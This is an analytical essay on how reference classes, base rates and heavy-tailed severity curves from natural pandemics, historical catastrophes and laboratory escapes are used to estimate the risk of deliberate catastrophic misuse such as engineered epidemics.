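# Reference classes for catastrophic misuse of advanced technology

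## What a reference class is and how it is used for rare catastrophes

A reference class is a set of past events with which a forecaster compares a new case to estimate how likely or how large it could be. Forecasters depend most on the choice of class when there are few past events of the kind they are forecasting, and there are very few for the catastrophic misuse of technology. No terrorist or lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic (a lone attacker here means one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or organisation). Anyone who estimates that risk therefore relies on other kinds of events, such as natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, terrorist attacks and large cyber incidents.

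Suppose a home insurer covers 10,000 houses and pays for 30 fires in a normal year. The 10,000 houses are the reference class. The base rate is how often the event occurs in the class per unit of exposure, which here is 30 divided by 10,000, or 0.3% per house per year. If a fire costs $50,000 on average, the insurer should expect to pay $150 per house per year, or $1.5 million in all. Then a wildfire destroys 1,000 of the houses at $300,000 each. The insurer owes $300 million, as much as 200 years of normal claims. Tail risk is the risk from rare events like this one, which are far larger than the typical event. Thirty years of claims might well include no wildfire, so an insurer who set prices from those years could go bankrupt even if its calculations were correct.

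### One event, many classes

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a life insurer that wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within 12 months. The insurer looks up past customers like Alice and counts how many died within a year. A class of people identical to her in every way would be empty, so the insurer has to choose which traits to match, such as age, weight or medical history, and different choices give different death rates.

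A single case belongs to many classes, and an event may be more frequent in one than in another. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866 with the example of a thirty-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class sits inside another, but not when two classes merely overlap, as residents of India and cancer patients do. Roth and Tolbert define the problem by this second situation, in which a case belongs to classes S₁ and S₂, neither class contains the other, and the event is more frequent in one than in the other.

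Philosophers often treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that defines a probability as a proportion within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, replied that versions of the rival theories face it as well. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, Alice has no unconditional probability of dying this year, only a probability given that she smokes, another given that she is forty, and so on. This removes the question of which probability is the true one, but Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because someone who has to act must still choose a condition.

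A risk estimate can depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses several classes to estimate the risk of an unprecedented event, human extinction caused by AI more capable than people. One class consists of other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovas, and gives an average fifty-year risk of about 0.005%. Another consists of species that met a newly arrived, much more capable species, and gives 6.7%. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, though a reasonable person might propose either class. Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that suits it. Lawyers have the same worry. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, starts from the complaint that statistical evidence in court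 can be manipulated if there is no principle for preferring some categories to others.

Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise is worth doing, for decent reasons. Psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman, found that people forecast better when they start with the record of similar cases (the "outside view") than when they reason only from the details of the case at hand. The best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. Comparing the classes also shows what a high or low estimate depends on. For example, someone with a high estimate of AI risk is probably relying on a comparison with what humans did to other animals, and can then defend that comparison openly.

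Data cannot settle such a dispute for rare catastrophes. Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when a forecaster makes many predictions of the same kind. Suppose two models of hospital readmission fit past records equally well but disagree about a large number of patients. A statistician can check what happened to those patients and show that at least one model is wrong. A single forecast about a single event, such as the probability of an engineered pandemic in the next decade, cannot be tested this way.

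### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

The widest class in this field is everything that has killed a noticeable share of humanity. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt assembled it from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He kept the events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of the people alive. Eleven of these happened after 1500, so the base rate is about 2% a year. For events that kill at least 10%, he estimates a rate of about 0.2% a year.

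Only the 2% figure comes from counting events. A draft of Steinhardt's essay *Base Rates for Catastrophe* lists them individually, and none since 1500 comes near 10%. The largest is World War II, at 3.1%. Steinhardt got the 0.2% figure from his observation that the frequency of events falls roughly as 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed, so an event ten times as deadly happens a tenth as often. His longer list, which goes back to antiquity, allows a rough check. It contains two events above 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (14.9%) and the Black Death in the fourteenth (27.2%). Two in about 2,000 years is 0.1% a year, half the rate the 1/r rule gives, which is close enough for a quantity this uncertain. The eleven events since 1500 fit the rule less well. Five or six of them should have killed more than 2% of humanity, but only World War II and the 1918 influenza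 did.

Six of the eleven events are famines, three are epidemics and two are the world wars. If the class includes only deliberate events, just the world wars remain, although the distinction is imprecise because bad government policy contributed to many famines. Two events in about 520 years is a rate of 0.4% a year, a fifth of the original rate. Both were wars that great powers fought for years with armies of millions, so they bear little resemblance to an attack by a terrorist cell. If the class is narrowed further to attacks by terrorists or lone attackers, it contains no events.

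An event that has never occurred can still have a rate above zero. A standard rule of thumb is that N years without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 3/N a year, or 0.6% a year for 520 years. Freitas-Groff instead uses a statistical starting assumption that amounts to adding half an event and half a quiet period to the record, which would give 0.1% a year for the same 520 years. He warns that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption when nobody has ever observed the event. The same five centuries therefore give a rate of 2%, 0.4%, or somewhere between zero and 0.6%, depending only on which events count as similar.

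### Frequency, severity and the heavy tail

The insurer's $150 per house was a product of two numbers, how often houses burn and what a fire costs. Risk analysts split catastrophes the same way:

expected annual deaths = events per year × average deaths per event

Expected annual deaths are the average number of deaths per year over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Separating frequency from severity matters because the evidence for each usually comes from different sources, and it can be good for one and worthless for the other.

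An average is not enough to describe severity. An exceedance probability is the probability that an event is larger than a given size, and listing these probabilities for several sizes describes the whole range of outcomes. The yearly frequencies below are Steinhardt's, and the other figures are calculated from them. The exceedance column is conditional on an event that kills at least 0.1% of humanity, and the last column assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate.

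| Share of humanity killed | Deaths at today's population | Events per year | Exceedance probability | Chance of at least one in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or more | 8 million | 0.08 (counted) | 100% | 86% |
| 1% or more | 80 million | 0.02 (counted) | 25% | 39% |
| 10% or more | 800 million | 0.002 (extrapolated) | 2.5% | 5% |

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a given size falls so slowly as size increases that a few very large events can account for most of the total harm. On Steinhardt's list, for example, World War II and the 1918 influenza together killed about as many people as the other nine events since 1500 combined. Under the 1/r rule, events ten times as deadly come a tenth as often, so events that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity would add as much to expected annual deaths as events that kill between 1% and 10%. About half of the expected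 deaths from events above the 1% line would then come from events of a size that has not occurred since the Black Death.

Deliberate violence also has a heavy tail. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined the historical trends in Steven Pinker's book *Better Angels* and concluded that large-scale atrocities killed far more people than most of the other kinds of violence Pinker covers.

There are no data on the most extreme catastrophes, so estimates of their odds depend on the assumed curve. Steinhardt notes that his curve already fails below 1%, since events that kill 0.1% are less common than 1/r implies. Either the lists omit many smaller disasters or the true curve is a log-normal, which also falls faster at the top and would make the 10% row too pessimistic. Estimates for war differ widely. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law, the family of curves to which 1/r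 belongs. *Can a war cause human extinction?* reports his figures second-hand. About one war in 200 would become at least twice as severe as World War II, and about three in 10,000 would kill 8 billion people or more. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes an exercise that used 111 types of curve and war deaths from 1816 to 2014, and the yearly odds of extinction came out "astronomically low". Braumoeller's figure is per war and the other is per year, but that explains very little of the difference. The estimates differ because the curves have different shapes beyond the largest war on record, where there are no observations to test them against.

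### Three uses of a pandemic comparison

Comparing an attack to a pandemic can mean at least three things, and people can easily switch between them without noticing.

The phrase "as bad as COVID-19" may only describe an amount of harm. Policymakers can use it to define which dangers a policy covers, and this requires only rough agreement on how many people died. Used this way, the comparison is not evidence about whether such an attack is likely, or even possible.

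A modeller may instead use the whole distribution of death tolls from natural epidemics, most of them small and a few enormous, and assume that the death toll of a deliberate epidemic would follow the same distribution. Researchers have fitted curves to past pandemics that can serve this purpose. The assumption is sound to the extent that deaths, once an outbreak is under way, depend on factors that do not vary with its origin, such as how people mix, how many are immune, and how well hospitals and governments respond.

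The boldest way to use a reference class is to borrow its frequency, but it is hard to see what would justify using the frequency of natural epidemics in a model of attacks. Steinhardt's list has three epidemics since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity, a frequency of about 0.6% a year. Natural epidemics typically begin when a pathogen passes from animals to people, while attacks begin when somebody decides to carry one out. There is no reason for the two to happen equally often, or for one to become more common when the other does.

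Evidence that supports one of these uses therefore does not carry over to the next. Suppose excellent evidence put the average death toll of a deliberate epidemic at 10 million. Expected annual deaths would be 100,000 if such epidemics happen once a century, but 1,000 if they happen once in 10,000 years. A more precise estimate of the death toll would not help determine which frequency is right. Likewise, a convincing argument that attacks are very rare does not limit how many people one of them could kill.

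### From nature and accident to intent

Catastrophes can be natural, accidental or deliberate, just as a house can burn because of lightning, faulty wiring or arson. Natural harm needs no human act to start it. An accident is unintended harm from a technology. Deliberate misuse is the use of a technology by someone who intends to cause harm. Most of the usable data cover natural harm and accidents, but the worry is about deliberate misuse, so nearly every estimate in this field takes a number from one category and applies it to another. Doing this requires three assumptions.

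Past events can help estimate the severity of a rare catastrophe if they cause harm by a similar mechanism. A house fire spreads in much the same way whether lightning or an arsonist started it, and data on natural pandemics are of some use for the same reason. But an arsonist can wait until the family is asleep. Freitas-Groff gives a general version of this point as one reason to distrust his own comparison with asteroids and supernovas: a threat that acts as an agent is likely to do more damage than one that arises by accident. Data from nature may therefore understate what a capable attacker could do. They may also overstate what an incompetent one would achieve, since a natural pandemic enters the record only after the pathogen has succeeded in spreading.

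Another assumption is that the rate is stable. Steinhardt tested whether catastrophes occurred at a constant rate per decade between 1500 and 1900, and two statistical tests did not reject this. The rate looks less stable in the twentieth century. By his broader count of events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, the first half of the century had nine famines and five major wars, while the second half had one of each. Epidemics changed less, with two in the first half and one in the second, followed later by COVID-19. Better records make recent centuries look worse, which may explain part of the pattern.

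New technology is the obvious reason to expect rates to change, but Steinhardt argues that novelty alone should not move an estimate far, because people have invented many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition. A technology deserves a higher estimate when it shares a property with things that have killed on that scale. In his view, engineered pathogens qualify because they are new and copy themselves, as epidemics do. He thinks AI qualifies too, and adds 10 percentage points for it to the 5% chance of a 10% catastrophe within 25 years. This addition is, as he says, a personal expectation, and is not calculated from a count of past events. Rates of deliberate harm can also change because attackers watch the defences and change their plans.

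The last assumption, a known number of opportunities, gets the least attention. A base rate is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities for them. The insurer knows that it covered 10,000 houses for a year. But most of the 520 years without an epidemic caused by a terrorist or lone attacker should not count as opportunities for an engineered epidemic, because nobody yet knew what a virus was. Steinhardt raises a related doubt about his own list, asking whether calendar years are the right unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if risk keeps pace with growth, the twentieth century should count as much as the previous nineteen combined. He does not see that pattern in his data, though he would like a closer analysis.

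The denominator for laboratory accidents can in principle be counted in laboratory-years, where one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. For attacks, it would have to be person-years of people who are able to cause an epidemic and want to. Nobody has counted these people, who have good reason to hide.

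## Natural pandemics as a guide to how deadly an attack could be

The record of natural epidemics is little help in estimating how often attacks will happen, but it may help in estimating how many people an attack would kill. Several groups of researchers have fitted curves to the recorded death tolls. The curves agree reasonably well within the range of those death tolls but disagree above it, and a large part of the expected deaths comes from epidemics larger than any recorded.

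### Epidemics since 1600

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 476 documented epidemics since 1600. They wanted each entry to be a new emergence of a disease that had run its natural course, so they merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, even in different parts of the world. They left out diseases that are still active, such as HIV/AIDS, malaria and COVID-19, and epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. Because it is often unclear how a modern epidemic ended, they fitted their curve only to the 395 epidemics that occurred up to 1945. Historians have figures for both deaths and duration for only 182 of these. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and for the remaining 105 only the dates survive.

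The researchers measure severity by what they call intensity:

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years, by one estimate, in a world of some 1.9 billion. That is 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. The rate for COVID-19 is 0.33, based on the count as of mid-2021. HIV/AIDS has killed roughly as many people as the 1918 influenza, but over decades, so its annual death rate is far lower.

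A generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the sizes of extreme events, fits the intensities well. With the published parameters it is:

share of epidemics above intensity i = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113]^(−0.71)

Here 0.001 is the smallest intensity the curve covers, about 8,000 deaths a year at today's population, and 0.38 is the share of epidemics above it. At high intensities the formula behaves like i^(−0.71), so epidemics at least ten times as intense are about a fifth as common. The curve puts 2.6% of all epidemics at or above the intensity of COVID-19, and 0.35% at or above that of the 1918 influenza. The fit hardly changed when the researchers altered every intensity at random by up to 50%, which is a fair test for death tolls this uncertain. This test does not account for missing entries. If chroniclers overlooked many small epidemics in the early centuries,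 the curve overstates the share that were large.

The exponent of −0.71 is for intensity, measured in deaths per head per year, but is easy to misread as an exponent for total deaths. Converting one into the other requires knowing how intensity and duration vary together, which Marani and colleagues do not estimate.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, reuse the curve to make an economic case for building vaccine factories early. They assume that its shape has stayed the same since 1600, but the number of epidemics per year has clearly changed, varying ninefold with a maximum of twelve in one year. They therefore take the shape from the long record and the frequency from 2000 to 2019, when they count seven years with one detectable epidemic and thirteen with none. That is 0.35 epidemics a year. Multiplying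 this by the 2.6% chance that an epidemic is at least as intense as COVID-19 gives about 0.9% a year, close to their own figure of roughly 1%.

The probabilities that Marani and colleagues first published were too high. The journal later issued a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the corrected paper gives much longer average waits:

| Event, at today's rate of epidemics | Intensity | Average wait, original | Average wait, corrected |
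|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | 129 years |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 523 years |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years | 879 years |

The original paper also gave a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19. The corrected version still prints this number in its opening summary, although its calculation now gives 17%. Both percentages assume a lifetime of 100 years and describe the middle row of the table, a COVID-19 that spread without lockdowns or contact tracing. For COVID-19 as it happened, a wait of 129 years implies a 54% chance over a century. The 38% figure is therefore too high for the scenario it describes, but too low as the chance of another COVID-19.

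These waits depend on the rate of emergence, which can change. Marani and colleagues estimate that when the 1918 influenza struck, the average wait for a pandemic that intense was 181 years, about a fifth of what it is today. Glennerster and colleagues attribute part of the decline in frequency to antibiotics and better hospitals, but note that climate change may bring more diseases from animals to people. If the rate of emergence tripled, the 17% would become 44%.

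### Why the average depends on a cap

Frequencies like these are enough to estimate the odds of another pandemic like that of 1918. Calculating expected annual deaths also requires an average severity, but a curve with an exponent of −0.71 has no finite average.

Epidemics ten times as intense are about a fifth as common, so they contribute about twice as much to the average (10 × 0.195 = 1.95). The band from 1 to 10 deaths per 1,000 adds twice as much as the band from 0.1 to 1, the band from 10 to 100 twice as much again, and so on without end. The sum is infinite. In general, the average of a quantity equals the area under its exceedance curve, and if nothing can exceed a cap C, that area is approximately:

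average intensity ≈ constant × C^(1 − 0.71) = constant × C^0.29

Every tenfold rise in the cap roughly doubles the average, since 10^0.29 is 1.95. Steinhardt's 1/r rule is the borderline case in which every band adds the same amount to the average.

An epidemic cannot kill more than 1,000 of every 1,000 people. Any lower cap assumes that something stops every epidemic before it kills everyone. For example, survivors may become immune, frightened people may keep apart, or the disease may never reach remote communities. These limits are all plausible, but nobody has measured the point at which they would halt the worst possible epidemic.

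To calculate an average, Glennerster and colleagues had to choose a cap on the intensity of epidemics. They set it at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people per year, matching the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million dead over three years. Under this cap, lives lost to pandemics cost the world $519 billion a year. The cost rises to $640 billion with double the cap and $1,283 billion with no cap short of extinction. They value a life at $1.3 million and allow for growing incomes. Converting the costs back into deaths on that basis gives about 240,000 expected deaths a year with the original cap and 590,000 without it. Both estimates use the same data, and the extra 350,000 deaths a year come entirely from epidemics more intense than any in the record used to fit the curve.

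The increase is 2.5-fold, less than the 3.2-fold that C^0.29 would give for a cap 56 times as high. This is probably because the baseline counts every epidemic beyond the cap as one exactly at the cap, while the uncapped version seems to drop the small part of the curve's probability that lies beyond 1,000 per 1,000.

The cap is probably conservative, as the paper says. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) includes older epidemics, and estimates that the Plague of Justinian killed between 25 and 100 million people out of 213 million in 541 and 542. Even the low figure is about 59 deaths per 1,000 per year, more than three times the cap. Sixth-century death tolls are unreliable, and antibiotics would now stop most plague, but the worst epidemic since 1600 is still a weak basis for a limit on how deadly a disease can be.

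### Other data, other curves

Cirillo and Taleb measured total deaths instead of intensity. Their list has 72 epidemics that killed more than 1,000 people each, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, a gap that suggests a heavy tail.

Their method accounts for the cap by stretching the scale of deaths so that the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020, moves to infinity, while the recorded death tolls hardly change. They then fit a generalized Pareto curve to the stretched figures for epidemics above about 200,000 deaths, some 25 of the 72, and convert the result back to real deaths. The fitted exponent is about −0.62. The average is infinite on the stretched scale, but after conversion it is 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million for the recorded ones. For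 all epidemics together, the average rises from the recorded 4.9 million to 7 million. Simply averaging the record therefore tends to underestimate the average death toll, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst cases.

With only 25 epidemics in the tail, the exponent is uncertain. The parameter that determines it is estimated at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The average is finite if that parameter is below 1, which is little more than one standard error away, and Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that more data could make the average finite. They got similar results after altering the death tolls by up to 20% and after randomly deleting up to seven epidemics, but neither check adds observations.

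Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits them equally well. When he simulated 72 epidemics from this curve, the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite average gave nearly the same results as they had for the real data. A power law was a viable alternative to the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. Even there, its exponent changed with the cut-off, as it would if the true curve were log-normal.

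Corral's statistical point is sound, but it is less reassuring than it seems. His published parameters imply an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, more than three times Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million. More than half of Corral's average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist, so the log-normal distribution also needs a cap. Whether the average is finite matters less than the shape of the distribution between the death toll of the largest recorded epidemic and the entire human population, a range in which neither side has any data.

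Exponential growth is one reason to expect tails this heavy. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that epidemics' growth rates can be thin-tailed even though their death tolls are not. Deaths grow at first roughly as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and t is time, so an epidemic that would multiply its deaths a thousandfold would multiply them a millionfold in the same time if its growth rate doubled. If r follows an exponential distribution with parameter λ, the chance that deaths exceed x is x^(−λ/t), which is a power law.

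Influenza alone gives a somewhat different curve. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) estimates that influenza pandemics kill 720,000 people in an average year, with a range of 430,000 to a million. It assumes two moderately severe pandemics per century, each killing about 0.025% of humanity, which account for only 37,000 of the yearly deaths. The other 680,000 come from severe pandemics, which have a 1.6% chance of occurring in any year and kill 0.58% of humanity on average. Only one influenza pandemic in history, that of 1918, was that severe, so Fan and colleagues fitted a curve to output from a commercial model that AIR Worldwide built for insurers. The curve has an exponent of −1.33, so its average is finite, but it describes the model's output and not a count of actual pandemics. The paper also mentions a later estimate of yearly deaths, by Madhav and others, that is substantially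 lower.

They also show how much the shape of the tail matters. An exponential curve with the same expected deaths from severe pandemics gives an average wait of 150 years for another 1918-type pandemic, close to the 175 years from their curve. For a pandemic that kills perhaps 100 million people, the average wait is 875 years on their curve and 27 million years on the exponential.

| Source | What the curve describes | Exponent | Effect of higher caps on the average |
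|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | Deaths per head per year, 1600–1945 | −0.71 | Each tenfold rise roughly doubles it |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Total deaths, 429 BC to 2020 | −0.62 | Each tenfold rise multiplies it by about 2.4 |
| Corral | Total deaths, same 72 epidemics | None (log-normal) | Finite, but over half lies above the world population |
| Fan and colleagues | Share of humanity killed by influenza | −1.33 | Each tenfold rise adds about half as much as the one before |

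Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Fan and colleagues expect a 1918-type pandemic every 175 years, and Marani and colleagues expect one every 879 years. Fan and colleagues mean the 1918 virus in today's world, where it would kill 21 to 33 million people. Marani and colleagues mean a pandemic that kills the same share of humanity as the 1918 one did, which would now be well over 100 million people. For a pandemic of about that size, Fan and colleagues estimate one every 875 years, nearly the same as Marani and colleagues' figure.

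The older estimate of 720,000 expected deaths from influenza alone is still three times Glennerster and colleagues' capped figure for all diseases. They say this is partly because the older estimate draws on a longer history and so gives too little weight to progress in medicine.

### From a natural epidemic to a deliberate one

Risk modellers have since used the record of natural epidemics to estimate how deadly attacks by lone individuals could be. They assume that if an attack starts an epidemic, its death toll follows the same distribution as those of natural epidemics. That distribution covers only outbreaks that spread, so they need other evidence, such as the record of laboratory escapes, to estimate the chance that an attack starts an epidemic.

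The assumption of a random draw matters a great deal when the tail is heavy. On the curve of Marani and colleagues, the most intense tenth of detectable epidemics accounts for 89% of the average intensity under the 17.8 cap, and for 97% if the only cap is extinction. If attackers could never produce an epidemic in that top tenth, the average attack would be between 8 and 29 times less intense than the average natural epidemic. If they could produce one every time, the average attack would be nine or ten times more intense. Beliefs about attackers can therefore change the answer more than the choice between published curves does.

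One reason to expect milder attacks is that attackers are limited to the strains and methods they can obtain. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of high estimates of biological risk, makes this case in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023). He quotes a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect a terrorist to end up with a poor strain and crude methods, and to cause far fewer casualties than the usual scenarios suppose. They also regard it as a myth that terrorists generally want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. Thorstad also cites a weapons expert who concluded that the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, never produced a weapon in 20 years that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

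The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks. Armies want weapons they can aim and control, which is hard to do with a contagious disease, so failure on the battlefield is weak evidence about the ability to start an epidemic. Jefferson's argument is better, but it concerns attackers with limited skills. It would be weaker if the skills they lack became more common or if expert help became easier to get.

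Modern medicine is another reason to expect fewer deaths. The 1918 virus infected a world without antibiotics or intensive care. If it had killed the same share of the 2015 population, about 125 million people would have died, but Fan and colleagues cite an estimate of 21 to 33 million, which is four to six times lower. Public measures can also help. Thorstad cites an estimate that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province cut cases there 67-fold by the end of February 2020.

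The severity distribution used by Marani and colleagues is based on epidemics from before 1946, and their calculation accounts for modern medicine only through the low number of epidemics in recent decades. An analyst who keeps that distribution but replaces the number of epidemics with a guess about attacks is in effect modelling an attack on a world without modern medicine. Some downward correction is therefore reasonable, and its size depends on whether a treatment exists and how fast it arrives. Glennerster and colleagues note that it took about two years after the discovery of COVID-19 to make enough vaccine for 70% of humanity.

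The argument that attacks could be deadlier than natural pandemics starts from intent, as in Freitas-Groff's warning about threats that act as agents. Because the distribution of deaths is heavy-tailed, even a modest ability to make outcomes more severe raises the average a lot. But intent without the ability to cause a severe outcome does not put an attack in the deadliest tenth.

An attacker who has started one epidemic may well be able to start another, whereas one natural emergence does not lead to the next. If each attempt were an independent draw from the severity curve, five attempts would raise the chance of at least one epidemic in the top 1% from 1% to almost 5%. Further releases of the same disease would not be independent, however, because some of the population would already be immune and the authorities would be on alert. Repetition mostly increases the number of events, so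 it belongs in the estimate of frequency, and making the severity curve heavier to allow for it as well would count it twice.

These arguments do not cancel out, because they apply to different attackers. Most of the reasons to expect fewer deaths concern attackers with little skill and few resources. The main reason to expect more concerns capable attackers, who are probably much rarer but would account for most of the expected deaths. A single curve based on natural pandemics, applied to both groups, will probably overestimate deaths from the typical attack but could still underestimate deaths from the worst.

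### Extinction

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. He puts it at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones, which is more than 300 times as high.

For natural pandemics, Ord relies mainly on the fossil record. He argues that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for the risk of extinction from all natural causes to exceed 0.1% per century. The rule of thumb for events that have never happened gives the same limit. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries, and 3 divided by 3,000 is 0.1%. Thorstad accepts this part of the argument and strengthens it by noting that the only mammal known to have died out from disease is a rat on Christmas Island.

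The fossil record also provides a rough check on the fitted curves. Extended to 1,000 deaths per 1,000, the curve of Marani and colleagues implies that a natural epidemic would kill everyone within a year about once every 33,000 years, a probability of 0.3% per century. A species that ran this risk for 3,000 centuries would have about one chance in 10,000 of surviving. The comparison is not exact, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups and few diseases could have spread between them. It still suggests that the curve bends downwards somewhere before extinction. Glennerster and colleagues say that the power law must break down before that point, but they cannot say where.

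Thorstad objects that Ord never derives his 1 in 10,000 estimate. Ord concedes that extinction is unlikely and that most of the remaining risk is permanent collapse, but he doesn't calculate the risk of collapse. Thorstad remarks that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. A reader of his essay correctly objected that the repeats should be drawn from natural pandemics in general, some of which could be far more lethal than COVID-19.

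The larger dispute is over the 1 in 30 estimate. Ord points to research that makes pathogens more dangerous, laboratory escapes, state weapons programmes and the spread of biotechnology to more people, some of whom may want to do great harm. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 22 people with chemical weapons but failed with biological ones. Thorstad examines each point and finds none that leads to extinction. A long US government report on the risky research considered no death toll above 80 million. The escapes suggest a danger of pandemics on the scale of 1918, which humanity survived. Thorstad denies that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that its motives would in any case not show what such a group could do. Another reader replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than now, and that nobody could have empirical evidence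 of that yet.

Thorstad is right that Ord's 1 in 30 does not follow from historical data. It is a judgement about future technology, which accounts for the factor of 300 between the two estimates. But this does not justify any particular low estimate. Thorstad's suggestion that extinction through a terrorist attack is "astronomically unlikely on priors" has no more support from the historical record than Ord's figure does. Humanity's survival for 3,000 centuries limits how high the natural risk could plausibly be, but not the risk from engineered pathogens, because nobody could make them for almost all of that time.

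Another part of Ord's evidence does apply to attacks. He observes that the great plagues killed 25 to 50% of the people in some regions, and that civilisation there faltered and then recovered. How a society copes with such losses probably depends more on how many people die than on whether anyone meant to kill them. The plagues are therefore some evidence that civilisation would also recover from an engineered pandemic that killed a similar share of a region's population, but there is no comparable record for higher death rates.

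## Laboratory accidents as a guide to release and spread

Laboratory accidents can help show how often a release causes no outbreak, because most of them infect one worker or nobody. The record of natural epidemics cannot show this. Unlike natural epidemics, both accidents and attacks begin with a human act that releases the pathogen.

### Three escapes

In May 1977 an influenza virus appeared in three places in northern China almost simultaneously, then spread around the world. It was mild, killing about 5 people in 100,000, slightly fewer than ordinary seasonal influenza, and it mainly infected people aged 26 or younger. The virus turned out to be nearly identical to strains from around 1950 that had since died out, so many older people were already immune. Influenza viruses normally change from year to year, so one that had hardly changed in 27 years had very probably been kept in a freezer.

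Researchers still dispute how the 1977 H1N1 virus got out. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compare a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial and a deliberate release, and favour the trial. Soviet and Chinese scientists were testing live influenza vaccines at the time, and a leading Chinese virologist later told a colleague that the virus came from trials in which several thousand military recruits received live virus. The virus also appeared in three places, which counts against a single accident. Rozo and Gronvall think a deliberate release unlikely, and conclude that nobody can settle the question without new evidence. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attribute the pandemic to an accidental release during laboratory work, a firmer claim than the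 evidence supports.

Furmanski (2015), in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, replied that it hardly matters which laboratory was responsible, because the virus came from one and nobody intended a pandemic. That is reasonable as an argument about policy, but the base rate depends on how people were first infected. The record of laboratory accidents includes one pandemic if a worker caught the virus by accident, but none if doctors gave it to thousands of recruits. In the second case, the right denominator for 1977 is the number of live-virus trials rather than laboratory-years.

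In April 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk ran for several hours without an exhaust filter and released anthrax over its surroundings. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak was limited to people exposed to the release itself.

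In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle and other livestock but rarely people, broke out in England. The virus escaped from the laboratory site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains, and reached several nearby farms. Dhawan and colleagues treat the laboratory origin as confirmed. Furmanski cites the outbreak as evidence that dangerous pathogens can escape even from state-of-the-art laboratories.

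Anthrax escaped through a vent at Sverdlovsk in 1979, foot-and-mouth virus probably escaped through a drain at Pirbright in 2007, and H1N1 influenza possibly escaped through a vaccine trial in 1977. Calculations of accident risk usually start with an infected laboratory worker, so they would have left out all three.

### How much goes unreported

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites an international survey that found 309 laboratory-acquired infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Staff errors in following procedures accounted for 69% of the incidents.

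The true number of infections is certainly higher. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) found nine infections in six years, or 1.5 a year, in a country where the law requires laboratories to report incidents. The international survey averages 14 a year. Canada cannot have a tenth of the world's laboratories, so either its laboratories are unusually dangerous or other countries miss many infections. The two studies may have counted slightly different things, but under-reporting is a much more likely explanation.

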